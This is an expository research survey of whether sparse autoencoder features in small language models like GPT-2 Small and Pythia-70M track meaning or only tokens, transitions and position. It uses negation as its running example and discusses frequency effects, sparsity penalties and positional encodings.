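# Telling meaning from surface form in the sparse autoencoder features of small language models

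## What is claimed when a feature is called semantic?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can describe. An SAE usually has thousands or tens of thousands of features, each active on some text and inactive on the rest. A person, or more often a second language model, looks at the text on which a feature is active and gives the feature a label, such as "legal terms" or "negation". The label is a guess, and a label like "negation" is a guess about meaning. But English speakers mostly express negation with a few very common words, so a feature that responds to one of those words can look much the same as one that responds to their meaning.

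### From tokens to feature activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, divides "She did not open the door." into seven tokens: six words and a full stop. A word's token includes the space before it, so the third token is " not".

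The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 512 in Pythia-70M, a smaller model from the research group EleutherAI. In GPT-2 Small, the vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the input. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds the result to it. The attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each token into a score for every candidate next token. Halfway through the network, the vector at " not" can therefore hold a mixture of information about the token itself, its position, the preceding words "She did", and what is likely to follow.

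Nobody can interpret those 768 numbers one by one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic, wrote an activation vector as a sum of simpler pieces:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token, $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Because there are more directions than dimensions, many different sums give the same vector. The method looks for a sum in which nearly all the strengths are zero.

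An SAE computes the strengths with an encoder and rebuilds the vector with a decoder. The standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The list $z$ has one entry per feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. For a single feature the encoder comes down to

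$$z_i = \max\big(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is that feature's row of the encoder matrix. The product is large when the token's vector points the same way as $w_i$, and the bias $b_i$ sets how large it has to be before the feature becomes active at all. Some SAEs use one matrix for both directions of travel. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did so for the residual stream of Pythia-70M.

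Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. Without pressure towards sparsity, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy the vector by giving each dimension its own feature and leave the remaining features unused. Gao and colleagues instead use an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$ and zeroes the rest, so the loss contains only the reconstruction error. A third variant, which *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes, learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it.

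In all three variants, a feature's activation at a token is a number computed only from the vector at that token, so a sentence of seven tokens gives seven numbers per feature. A feature can depend on earlier words only if attention has already added information about them to the vector. To say that a feature is active on a sentence, one must first reduce the seven numbers to one, commonly by taking the largest.

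The loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing vectors from a few active features, and it contains no term for meaning. The features get labels only after training.

### One pair of sentences, four readings

Take two sentences:

- She did not open the door.
- She opened the door.

The two sentences differ in meaning, since the first denies what the second asserts. They also differ in form. Only the first contains the token " not" and the very common token sequence "did not". The verb is the bare form " open" in the first and the past form " opened" in the second. The two extra words in the first also move everything after them two positions to the right, so " the" is the fifth token of the first sentence and the third token of the second.

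Suppose a feature is active on the first sentence and inactive on the second. It may be lexical, responding to a particular token such as " not" or a fixed run of tokens such as "did not". *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports many features that activate on one vocabulary item and its variants, concentrated in the earliest layer. The feature may instead be syntactic, responding to a grammatical pattern whatever words fill it, such as a form of "do" that supports a bare verb. It may also be positional. A feature that is active on the sixth token of any input will activate on " door" in the first sentence but not on the second sentence, which has only five tokens. Or the feature may be semantic, responding to the denial of the event.

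Three more sentences are enough to pull these readings apart, at least on paper.

| Sentence | Lexical: " not" | Syntactic: "do" with a bare verb | Positional: sixth token | Semantic: the opening did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not open the door. | active | active | active | active |
| She opened the door. | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| She did open the door. | silent | active | active | silent |
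| She never opened the door. | silent | silent | active | active |
| She not only opened the door but held it. | active | silent | active | silent |

The first two rows, which are the original pair, cannot help us choose between the four readings, because all four predict the same result. Even a thousand pairs built in the same way would not help us choose.

A grammarian would say that "not only" in the last row does contain a negation, with "only" as the thing it negates. The row has the entry it does because the semantic column refers to a particular meaning, the denial that the door was opened. "Negation" by itself is too vague a label to test. It could mean the denial of an event, any use of a negative operator, or a general air of refusal and failure, and an ordinary sentence can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

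Negation also involves both grammar and meaning. It reverses the conditions under which a sentence is true, which is a matter of meaning. But English grammar also has its own rules for negation. The negated past tense of "open" requires "did", and words such as "yet" and "any" are much more natural after a negative than in a plain assertion. A feature that closely tracks the grammar of negation would therefore activate on negated meanings most of the time, without being a feature for the meaning.

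The field's vocabulary makes this harder to see, because SAE studies often use "syntactic" for any kind of surface form. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to a feature for "The" at the start of sentences and to one for a capitalised first word. *A black box made less opaque part 2*, a study of GPT-2 Small, treats "2 + 2" and "two plus two" as different in syntax and identical in semantics. A linguist would say that the "The" feature concerns word and position, the capitalisation feature concerns spelling, and the two sums differ in notation. Conversely, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note, divides features into positional ones and "semantic" ones, which depend only on the token's identity. A feature that detects only " not" would therefore be semantic in one study and syntactic in another,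 but in the terms used here it is lexical, which is a separate category from both.

Bhalla and colleagues draw the line there because they assume that the semantic content of a passage stays stable from one token to the next while its grammar changes quickly. They use the topic of a question as a proxy for its semantics. This works for a topic like "plant biology", but it works badly for negation, which is part of meaning even though it often applies to only a single clause.

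### What the label predicts

Automatic labels tend to leave unclear whether a feature is lexical or semantic. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with machine-written descriptions, lists two descriptions for a feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. One language model described it as "instances of the word 'not'" in phrases about a negative outlook or obstacle, and another as "the negation of statements or propositions". The first description is mostly lexical and the second is semantic. Only the second implies that the feature should activate on "She never opened the door", which expresses negation without the word "not".

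One of Neuronpedia's labels for a feature in layer 0 is "negations or phrases indicating 'not' followed by contrasting information or actions". The part about what follows cannot be right, because the SAE at that point receives only the sum of the token's vector and the position's vector. Attention has not yet run, so this input contains no information about neighbouring words. The feature may still respond to more than spelling. Its direction most strongly promotes " not" and its capitalised variants, but " never", " neither" and " hardly" are also among the top ten tokens. The learned vector for a word can reflect its similarity to related words, so a feature may respond to a small family of negative words rather than a single one, which would still make it a lexical feature.

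Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 10 with the label "phrases indicating a negation or contradiction". The ten tokens its direction promotes most include " necessarily", " yet" and " allowed", which are natural continuations of "not". They also include the fragments "orious", "epad" and "eworthy", which make no sense after a negation but complete the words "notorious", "notepad" and "noteworthy". This list describes which predictions the direction would raise, not which texts activate the feature, so it is not conclusive on its own. Still, it fits a feature about the token " not" better than one about contradiction.

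*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models larger than GPT-2 Small, sets out three conditions for a feature to count as tracking reasoning. The feature should be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active elsewhere. It should not become active on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". It should stay stable when someone rewrites the text in another style but keeps the logic intact. These conditions also apply, with little change, to features said to track other meanings. For negation, they give three predictions.

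1. The feature is active across the different wordings that express the meaning: "did not open", "never opened", "failed to open", "nobody opened".
2. The feature is silent when the wording appears without the meaning, as in "She not only opened the door but held it."
3. The feature's activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the words of a given text and leaves its meaning alone.

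The first and third predictions overlap, but one can fail without the other. A feature might be active on all four wordings yet lose most of its strength whenever "did not" becomes "never". It would pass a check for presence but fail a check for stability, most likely because its activation still depends heavily on the exact words.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate the same demands with backtracking, which means abandoning a plan partway through a chain of reasoning. A writer can say that the route is blocked and propose another without using the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word with no change of plan. Wang, Yang and colleagues count a feature as high-level only if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts share a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, is enough to explain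 the activations. The second requirement is harder to meet, and people tend to skip it when they look at a feature casually.

Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. A fair complaint about it is that an SAE may spread one meaning over several features. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on the apostrophe in the negative contractions "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't", but not on every apostrophe. The feature does not track negation in general, because "did not" has no apostrophe, yet it may be one piece of how a model handles negation. Under the three predictions, the label "negation" would fail for this feature and a narrower label would pass. That seems the right outcome, because the predictions test whether a particular label fits, and a feature that does not fit one label may fit another.

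A semantic claim in this sense also does not imply that the model understands anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* adopts what it calls a behaviourist framework for the meaning of SAE features, on the grounds that language models have no senses and do not use language as people do. It anchors the features' meanings to the ordinary meanings of the prompts. The three predictions are behavioural in the same way, because they concern when a feature is active on texts whose meaning human readers can agree on.

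### Why small models, and who relies on the labels

Much of this work uses models that are tiny by current standards, for practical reasons. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs with 24,576 features each and reported that training one took about three hours. On average, 12 to 71 of an SAE's features are active per token, depending on the layer. Gao and colleagues released another set for the same model, and Neuronpedia hosts SAEs for Pythia-70M. Anyone with a modest computer can therefore look up a feature, write a few sentences and see which tokens activate it. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, a researcher can even pass every token at every position through the SAE instead of sampling.

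A small model may lack the concept that a feature's label names. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, concludes that GPT-2 Small fails to encode logical negation as an abstraction. If this is right, every "negation" label on a feature of that model overstates what the feature represents.

Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for a specific feature, change its behaviour in predictable ways, and show that it uses a given property of the data. Each of these uses depends on the feature's description being right. A monitor built on a "negation" feature that actually detects the token " not" would miss "She never opened the door" and raise a false alarm at "not only". Someone who amplified the feature to make a model contradict its user might get more sentences with "not necessarily" in them.

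The GPT-2 Small study with "2 + 2" and "two plus two" ran into this problem. *A black box made less opaque part 1* reports that the most active features for each category of text, from Python code to casual conversation, had Neuronpedia descriptions that nearly always suited the category, and judges that they made intuitive sense. The second part used new texts in the same categories, with different wording, and most of the features from the first part barely responded to them. The main exceptions were in categories full of distinctive symbols, such as emoji and mathematical operators.

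## Why do so many features follow common tokens and transitions?

An SAE lowers its training loss most by learning features for vectors that recur often, which in ordinary text are the vectors of common words and common word sequences. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) argues that this is why so many features in a popular set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small follow single tokens or pairs of tokens. The argument relies on the observations that short sequences recur constantly in text and that the last few tokens determine most of a vector.

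### Short sequences recur and long ones do not

Each sequence of training text starts with a special marker. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the vector at the marker is the same in every sequence. The vector at the next token depends only on which token it is. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a given layer can produce at most 50,257 different vectors at that position. At the position after that, it can produce up to about 2.5 billion.

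Some token sequences are far more common than others in real text. Dooms and Wilhelm counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. According to an online version of *Tokenized SAEs*, about 2,000 n-grams occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one.

If a feature for a common pair and a feature for a rare pair each remove the same squared error whenever their pair occurs, but the common pair occurs a million times as often, its feature removes a million times as much error over training. An SAE has a limited number of features, so training tends to use them for common patterns.

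In layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that the SAE reconstructs a token's vector more accurately, and with fewer active features, when the token is more common. The relation is weaker for token pairs, probably because the most common pairs, such as " of the" and ", but", consist of tokens that are already very common individually.

The counting argument, though, covers only the first few positions of a sequence. The two researchers trained their own SAEs on sequences of 256 tokens, and by the hundredth token hardly any history will occur twice. If the vector there depended heavily on the whole history, " not" after "did" would give a different vector each time, and a feature would have no recurring pattern to capture.

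### How much the last few tokens determine

In practice the vector depends mostly on recent tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 Small on full prompts, then on the marker followed by only the last n tokens. They compared the two vectors at the final token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation of the full-prompt vector throughout the network.

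For about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, they also searched for the single token that, when processed on its own, gives the vector closest to the one at the end of the prompt. More than 20% of the time, it was the prompt's own last token or the same word with different capitals or spacing. This held in every layer of every model they tried, including Gemma 2B, a larger model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A random guess among that many tokens would almost never be right.

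So the vector at " not" in "She did not" should resemble the vector at " not" in most other sentences with "did not", even late in a paragraph. The counting argument then applies well beyond the start of a sequence.

This claim is only about distance, however. The online version of *Tokenized SAEs* explicitly does not claim that the last few tokens let the model predict as well as the full context does. Information from the wider passage may take up a small share of the vector and still matter a great deal to the prediction. Because the SAE's loss measures squared distance, capturing a small component reduces the loss only slightly, however much the model relies on that component. This is probably the most worrying part of the argument for anyone hoping to find meanings in SAE features.

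### What the features of GPT-2 Small respond to

Dooms and Wilhelm examined the SAEs that Joseph Bloom released, which they call RES-JB. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The two groups must overlap. For example, a feature for " not" also helps to rebuild the vector after "did not".

Their most direct evidence is a prediction test in layer 8. They ran single tokens through the model, each on its own after the marker, and recorded which features became active. They then used the results to predict which tokens would activate each feature in longer text. About 76% of the features responded to at least one single token. Among these, the prediction matched the top token for 39% and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of all features in the layer.

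Those are high numbers for a layer two thirds of the way through the network, where one might hope for more abstract features. They don't rule out an effect of context, since a feature that responds to " not" on its own may respond more or less strongly after particular words.

The remaining 24% of features need some context to activate. The researchers also tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and a minority of the layer 8 features responded to none of them. They judged that these features show more interesting semantic behaviour than the rest. The size of this minority is unclear because the online version gives about 24% for features that no short sequence activates, while the paper gives the same figure for features that no single token activates. According to the online version, more features in later layers respond to common pairs than to common single tokens.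 This makes sense, since attention has had more opportunities to bring in the preceding word.

Dooms and Wilhelm also described the first 21 features of Bloom's layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine follow a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With". Four follow a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". One is active on whatever token comes after "sorry" or "apologize". They were unsure about two, which they marked "Not sure" and "Really not sure".

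One entry in the list reads "Causality", followed by the phrases "by a" and "due to". The notes give no reason to think that this feature responds to causes described without either phrase, as in "The frost killed the plants", though someone who saw only the word "causality" would expect it to.

### A lookup table for tokens

If single-token vectors use up the features, one remedy is to supply those vectors separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the SAE adds the current token's entry to its reconstruction:

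$$\hat{a}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(a_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at a position whose token is $t$. The first two terms are the usual reconstruction from the feature activations $f(a_t)$, and $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is the token's entry in the table. The entry starts as a scaled copy of the vector the model produces when given only that token, and training then adjusts it. The encoder doesn't use the table, so the formula for a feature's activation is unchanged. But the features now have less to reconstruct. For " not", they only need to account for the difference between this occurrence and a typical one.

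In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the SAEs with a table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active features per token. The share of features that activate on any single token fell below 5% in all of them. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the token features largely disappear once the table makes them unnecessary. The drawback is dead features, which hardly ever activate. According to the online version of *Tokenized SAEs*, they make up 10% to 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10, up to twice as many as in comparable SAEs without a table.

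It is harder to say whether the new features are closer to meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions). In the table below, "Top-k" means an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations.

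| SAE, layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Bloom's SAE, no table | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The researchers call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small. Some of the improvement may also come from weak baselines. Bloom's SAE, in the last row, has no table, yet it scores 2.5 for complexity, much closer to the SAEs with a table than to the others without one.

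Their list of features from the top-k SAE with a table also includes many that follow surface form. One responds to "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that", another to a number followed by a unit such as "feet" or "meters", and another to "in the" plus any token. Of the roughly 25 features they categorised, they put only one, for film plots, under an overall theme. The table has an entry for " not" but none for "did not", so a feature for the pair is still useful. They suggest tables for longer sequences as future work.

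A feature can also appear complex on such measures even if it is unrelated to meaning. The online version of *Tokenized SAEs* acknowledges that a feature may fail to respond to single tokens because it depends strongly on position.

### Features for exactly one word

Lexical features are much less numerous under a stricter count that includes only features for a single vocabulary item. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million features in five models and found that these single-token features become much rarer as models grow. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a closely related analysis of 3.9 million features in six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* In GPT-2 Small, they find only 364 single-token features among nearly 295,000 features, with 331 in layer 0 and one in layer 8.

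This looks like a flat contradiction of the 35% to 45%, but the two studies count different things. Cho and colleagues take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and apply three rules. The highest activation $v_1$ must stand clear of the next one, $v_2$:

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \ge 0.3$$

For a feature to enter the strict count, one word and its variants must fill at least 60% of the 20 places, and the token must be a complete word. A feature that responds about equally to " not" and " never" fails the first rule, although it is clearly lexical. Dropping only the complete-word rule raises the count from 364 to 4,227. That is only 1.4% of all the features, so most of the disagreement must have another source, presumably the many features that respond to several tokens. The strict count is therefore a lower bound on the number of lexical features and a poor estimate of the total.

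The strict count also complicates the explanation based on token frequency. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, only 5.7% of single-token features belong to the 1,000 most common tokens, while 66.5% belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency. If features were allocated in proportion to frequency, the most common tokens would have most of them. Cho and colleagues tested a frequency-proportional allocation and rejected it.

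The groups differ in size, so these percentages don't show how likely a token in each group is to have its own feature. If each feature has its own token, about 19 of the thousand most common tokens have a feature (roughly 1.9%), as do about 220 of the next nine thousand (2.4%) and about 92 of the remaining forty thousand (0.2%). A very common token is therefore almost as likely as a moderately common one to have its own feature, and both are around ten times as likely as a rare token. Frequency matters, but beyond a certain point, more frequent tokens are not more likely to have such a feature.

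Cho and colleagues suggest that the model can rely on features of the context for very common words. A very common token may also get several features, each for a different context. Cunningham and colleagues found something like this for the apostrophe. They describe three features that respond to it, depending on the surrounding text. One is the feature for "don't" and "won't", another responds to the apostrophe in "I'll", "We'll" and "They'll", and removing the third mainly lowers the model's prediction of "s".

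The token " not" is one of the most common in English, so something similar may well happen to it. We would then expect separate features for " not" after "did", " not" after "is" and " not" before "only". Features of this kind detect transitions, so a strict count of single-token features leaves them out.

The counts depend on the SAE as well as the model. At comparable model sizes, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found that the share of single-token features in layer 0 was about 46 times as high in one family of SAEs as in another.

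### Why a sparsity penalty keeps a cue and drops the content

Frequency explains which vectors an SAE learns to rebuild well. A second pressure acts on each vector separately and would exist even if all sequences were equally common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which set out the three conditions for a reasoning feature, derives this pressure from a deliberately simple model.

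They write an activation vector as the sum of a cue and some content:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue looks the same every time, such as the token "wait" in a chain of reasoning. It lies along one fixed direction $v_1$ with strength $a$. The content is what varies between texts that show the same behaviour. It is a random vector $g$ spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and $b$ sets its strength. A component's energy is its squared length.

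An SAE with a perfect set of features, one for each of the $k$ directions and all at right angles, could rebuild $h$ exactly if there were no sparsity penalty. With a penalty $\lambda$, the best activations $z$ minimise the usual loss, which is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total size of the activations. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into $k$ separate ones. If $h$ has the value $x$ along some direction, the best activation is $x$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, the same amount for every direction. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activation is exactly zero, and that direction is missing from the reconstruction.

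A cue concentrated in one direction pays the charge once. Content with the same total energy, spread over many directions, has only a little in each, and most of these amounts fall below the threshold. The theorem of Ma and colleagues puts a ceiling on the content energy that survives on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\big] \le b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

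where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve. As the number of content directions grows, $u$ grows with its square root, and the ceiling falls exponentially.

Take $a = b = 1$, a penalty of 0.5 and 100 content directions. The cue and the content then have equal energy on average. The penalty shrinks the cue by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75, so the cue keeps $0.75^2$, or about 56%, of its energy. The content has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction. Here $u = 2.5$, and the theorem allows at most about 1.4% of the content's energy to survive. The exact average is lower, about 0.24%, because usually only one or two of the hundred directions exceed the threshold of 0.25. The content loses so much because its energy is spread over many directions. If the same average energy were spread over ten directions instead of a hundred, about 24% would survive.

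Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations. A strong cue is almost certain to be among them, but the share of the content they capture shrinks towards zero as the number of content directions grows with $K$ fixed.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions, and the paper presents it as motivation for its experiments with inserted tokens and rewordings. The theorem covers the best activations for a fixed set of features and leaves out the training that produces those features. Real SAE features are not at right angles to one another, and real content is unlikely to spread evenly. If some kinds of content recur, training could give them features of their own, and the SAE would then represent them as sparsely as any cue.

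The theorem penalises whatever part of the vector spreads over many directions, whether or not that part carries meaning. Suppose a model used one fixed direction for denial, and that direction appeared equally in "did not open", "never opened" and "nobody opened". Denial would then be the stable cue, and the penalty would suppress the varied wording. The theorem predicts a surface feature for negation only if the model has no such direction, or has one too weak to overcome the penalty.

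### How a detector of "did not" comes to look like negation

Suppose GPT-2 Small has no strong and stable direction for denial in some middle layer. The vector at " not" in "She did not open the door" still resembles the vector at " not" in thousands of other sentences, because " not" follows " did" in all of them. A feature for what these vectors share reduces reconstruction error in every one of those sentences. The differences between the sentences, such as who did not do what, vary too much for a few features to capture. Training would therefore tend to produce a feature that responds to " not" after " did".

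Someone who looks up this feature finds passages such as "did not reply", "did not know" and "did not open". The subjects, verbs and topics all differ, so the feature seems general. All the passages express negation, as "did not" nearly always does in English, so the labels "negation" and "the words 'did not'" both fit every passage.

A feature that covers several transitions would be even more convincing. Dooms and Wilhelm found that less common tokens tend to share a feature with tokens of similar meaning, as "shown that" and "found that" did in one of their SAEs. If "did not", "does not" and "could not" similarly shared a feature, that feature would stay active when the tense or the auxiliary verb changed. It would seem to follow one meaning through several wordings, although all of them contain " not".

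Automatic labels can describe something broader than the word a feature responds to, even in the simplest cases. Cho and colleagues looked at single-token features in GPT-2 Small, which respond almost entirely to one word. They found that the Neuronpedia description contained the token that activated the feature most for 64% of these features. Some of the other descriptions may contain a variant of the word, such as "comment" for "commenting".

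## How can token position pass for meaning?

A feature that is more active at later token positions can separate negated sentences from affirmative ones even if it doesn't depend on the words, because negation usually makes an English sentence longer. GPT-2 Small adds position information to every token's vector at the input, and although Pythia-70M doesn't, it can probably still compute position.

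### How position enters the vectors

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, write GPT-2's sum of a token vector and a position vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \theta_W[w_i] + \theta_P[i]$$

where $\theta_W[w_i]$ is the vector for the token $w_i$ and $\theta_P[i]$ is one of 1,024 position vectors. The vector at " not" is therefore different at the third position and the thirteenth before any layer has run.

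The difference persists in later layers. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the vectors at each position over thousands of texts, which leaves what the position contributes. In GPT-2 these averages follow a smooth, often spiral curve. Their size relative to the full vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, a much larger model with the kind of position encoding that Pythia uses.

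That encoding, called rotary, works inside attention. Each token has a query vector, which attention compares with the key vectors of earlier tokens to decide how much to take from each. Rotary encoding turns queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\,k$$

so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they stand in the input. Nothing adds a position vector to the residual stream. In layer 0 of Pythia-70M, " not" has the same vector everywhere.

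Pythia's features may still carry information about position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, studied models with no position encoding and could still read absolute position from the models' internal vectors. They suspect that the models infer it from the number of earlier tokens that attention can reach. For example, an attention head that spreads its attention evenly takes a third of its input from the first token at position 3, and a tenth at position 10. If the first token's vector is recognisable, that fraction reveals the position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose another route. Vectors at nearby positions resemble each other more than vectors at distant ones, and this can happen even in untrained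 models.

### The first token is a special case

Gao and colleagues report that in most layers of GPT-2 Small, the vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as the others. Other tokens attend to that position when attending elsewhere would be of little use.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction. In GPT-2 Small the share was 96.66%, but it fell to 3.89% when they excluded the first position. In Pythia-160M it fell only from 92.41% to 88.16%, so some later tokens must have extreme vectors too. Their GPT-2 SAEs could use 64 features per token, and on tokens with extreme vectors, about 63 of the 64 were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction.

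This matters for a test sentence such as "Nobody opened the door." If nothing precedes the sentence, "Nobody" is both the negative word and the first token, so most of the features active on it may have nothing to do with negation. Putting neutral text in front and ignoring the first position should solve the problem in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, one would also have to ignore later tokens with unusually long vectors.

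### Position features in layer 0

The clearest example of positional features comes from the SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer. In 2024 two researchers computed its features' activations for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so there are about 6.4 million combinations within that length. Because the input is just a token vector plus a position vector, each feature has a simple form:

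$$z_i(t,p) = \max\big(0,\; w_i\cdot\theta_W[t] + w_i\cdot\theta_P[p] + c_i\big)$$

Here $t$ is the token, $p$ is the position and $c_i$ collects the constants. To find the positional features, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its position score:

$$s_i = \max_p \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} z_i(t,p)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Only about 50 of the 24,576 features had a substantial score. Most of them are active over a range of neighbouring positions, whatever the token. Neighbouring position vectors are so similar that a separate feature for each of the 128 positions would be wasteful.

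The score is good at finding pure position features but poor at finding mixtures of position and token. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on " not" at positions 3 to 5 and is inactive otherwise. Its average over 50,257 tokens at those positions is about 0.0002, so it would appear not to depend on position. A feature that is active on every token at every position would get a high score, although position doesn't affect it. Interpreting the score therefore requires looking at the whole curve of averages as well as its peak.

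The researchers then tried positions beyond 128, where the SAE's reconstructions were worse than random vectors of similar length. Positional features and token features became active in the wrong places. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" became active on the word fragment "leep". This can happen because training never constrained the formula's $w_i\cdot\theta_P[p]$ term for positions above 128, so the term can push a feature over its threshold on a token that wouldn't normally activate it. SAEs for Pythia don't seem to have this problem. With GPT-2 Small it is easy to miss, because the model accepts 1,024 tokens and gives no warning when a passage is too long for the SAE.

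Individual neurons, as well as SAE features, can detect position. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in GPT-2 Medium, mostly in layers 0 to 2, that respond to absolute position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes similar neurons and adds the useful criterion that their activation pattern by position stays the same across different kinds of text. In an informal analysis of SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, average feature activation rose and fell about twice over the 1,024 positions in most layers. The pattern disappeared when the researcher set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them.

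### Position among the dense features

SAE training favours features that are rarely active, yet most SAEs contain some "dense features", which are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines what these features do, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

For each dense feature, one study measured how far the residual stream pointed in the feature's direction at every token of 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. It then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this measurement and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. This correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises, and −1 if it always falls as the other rises. The study counted a feature as tracking position if any of its correlations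 was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole input appeared throughout the model.

The paragraph features did not respond when the researchers added line breaks for formatting alone, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries. A rank correlation can miss features that depend on position, though, because it picks up a steady rise or fall. It would be near zero for a feature that is active only in the middle of the input, as some layer 0 features are.

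Position trackers are one of six classes in the study. Some of the others also concern form more than content. "Meaningful-word" features distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "did". Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Nullspace features have little effect on which token comes next, but some regulate how confident the prediction is. PCA features rebuild the direction along which the vectors vary most. Context-binding features stay active over long stretches of text and seem to stand for a different idea in each text. One appeared to follow facts about a casino in one passage and about healthcare in another.

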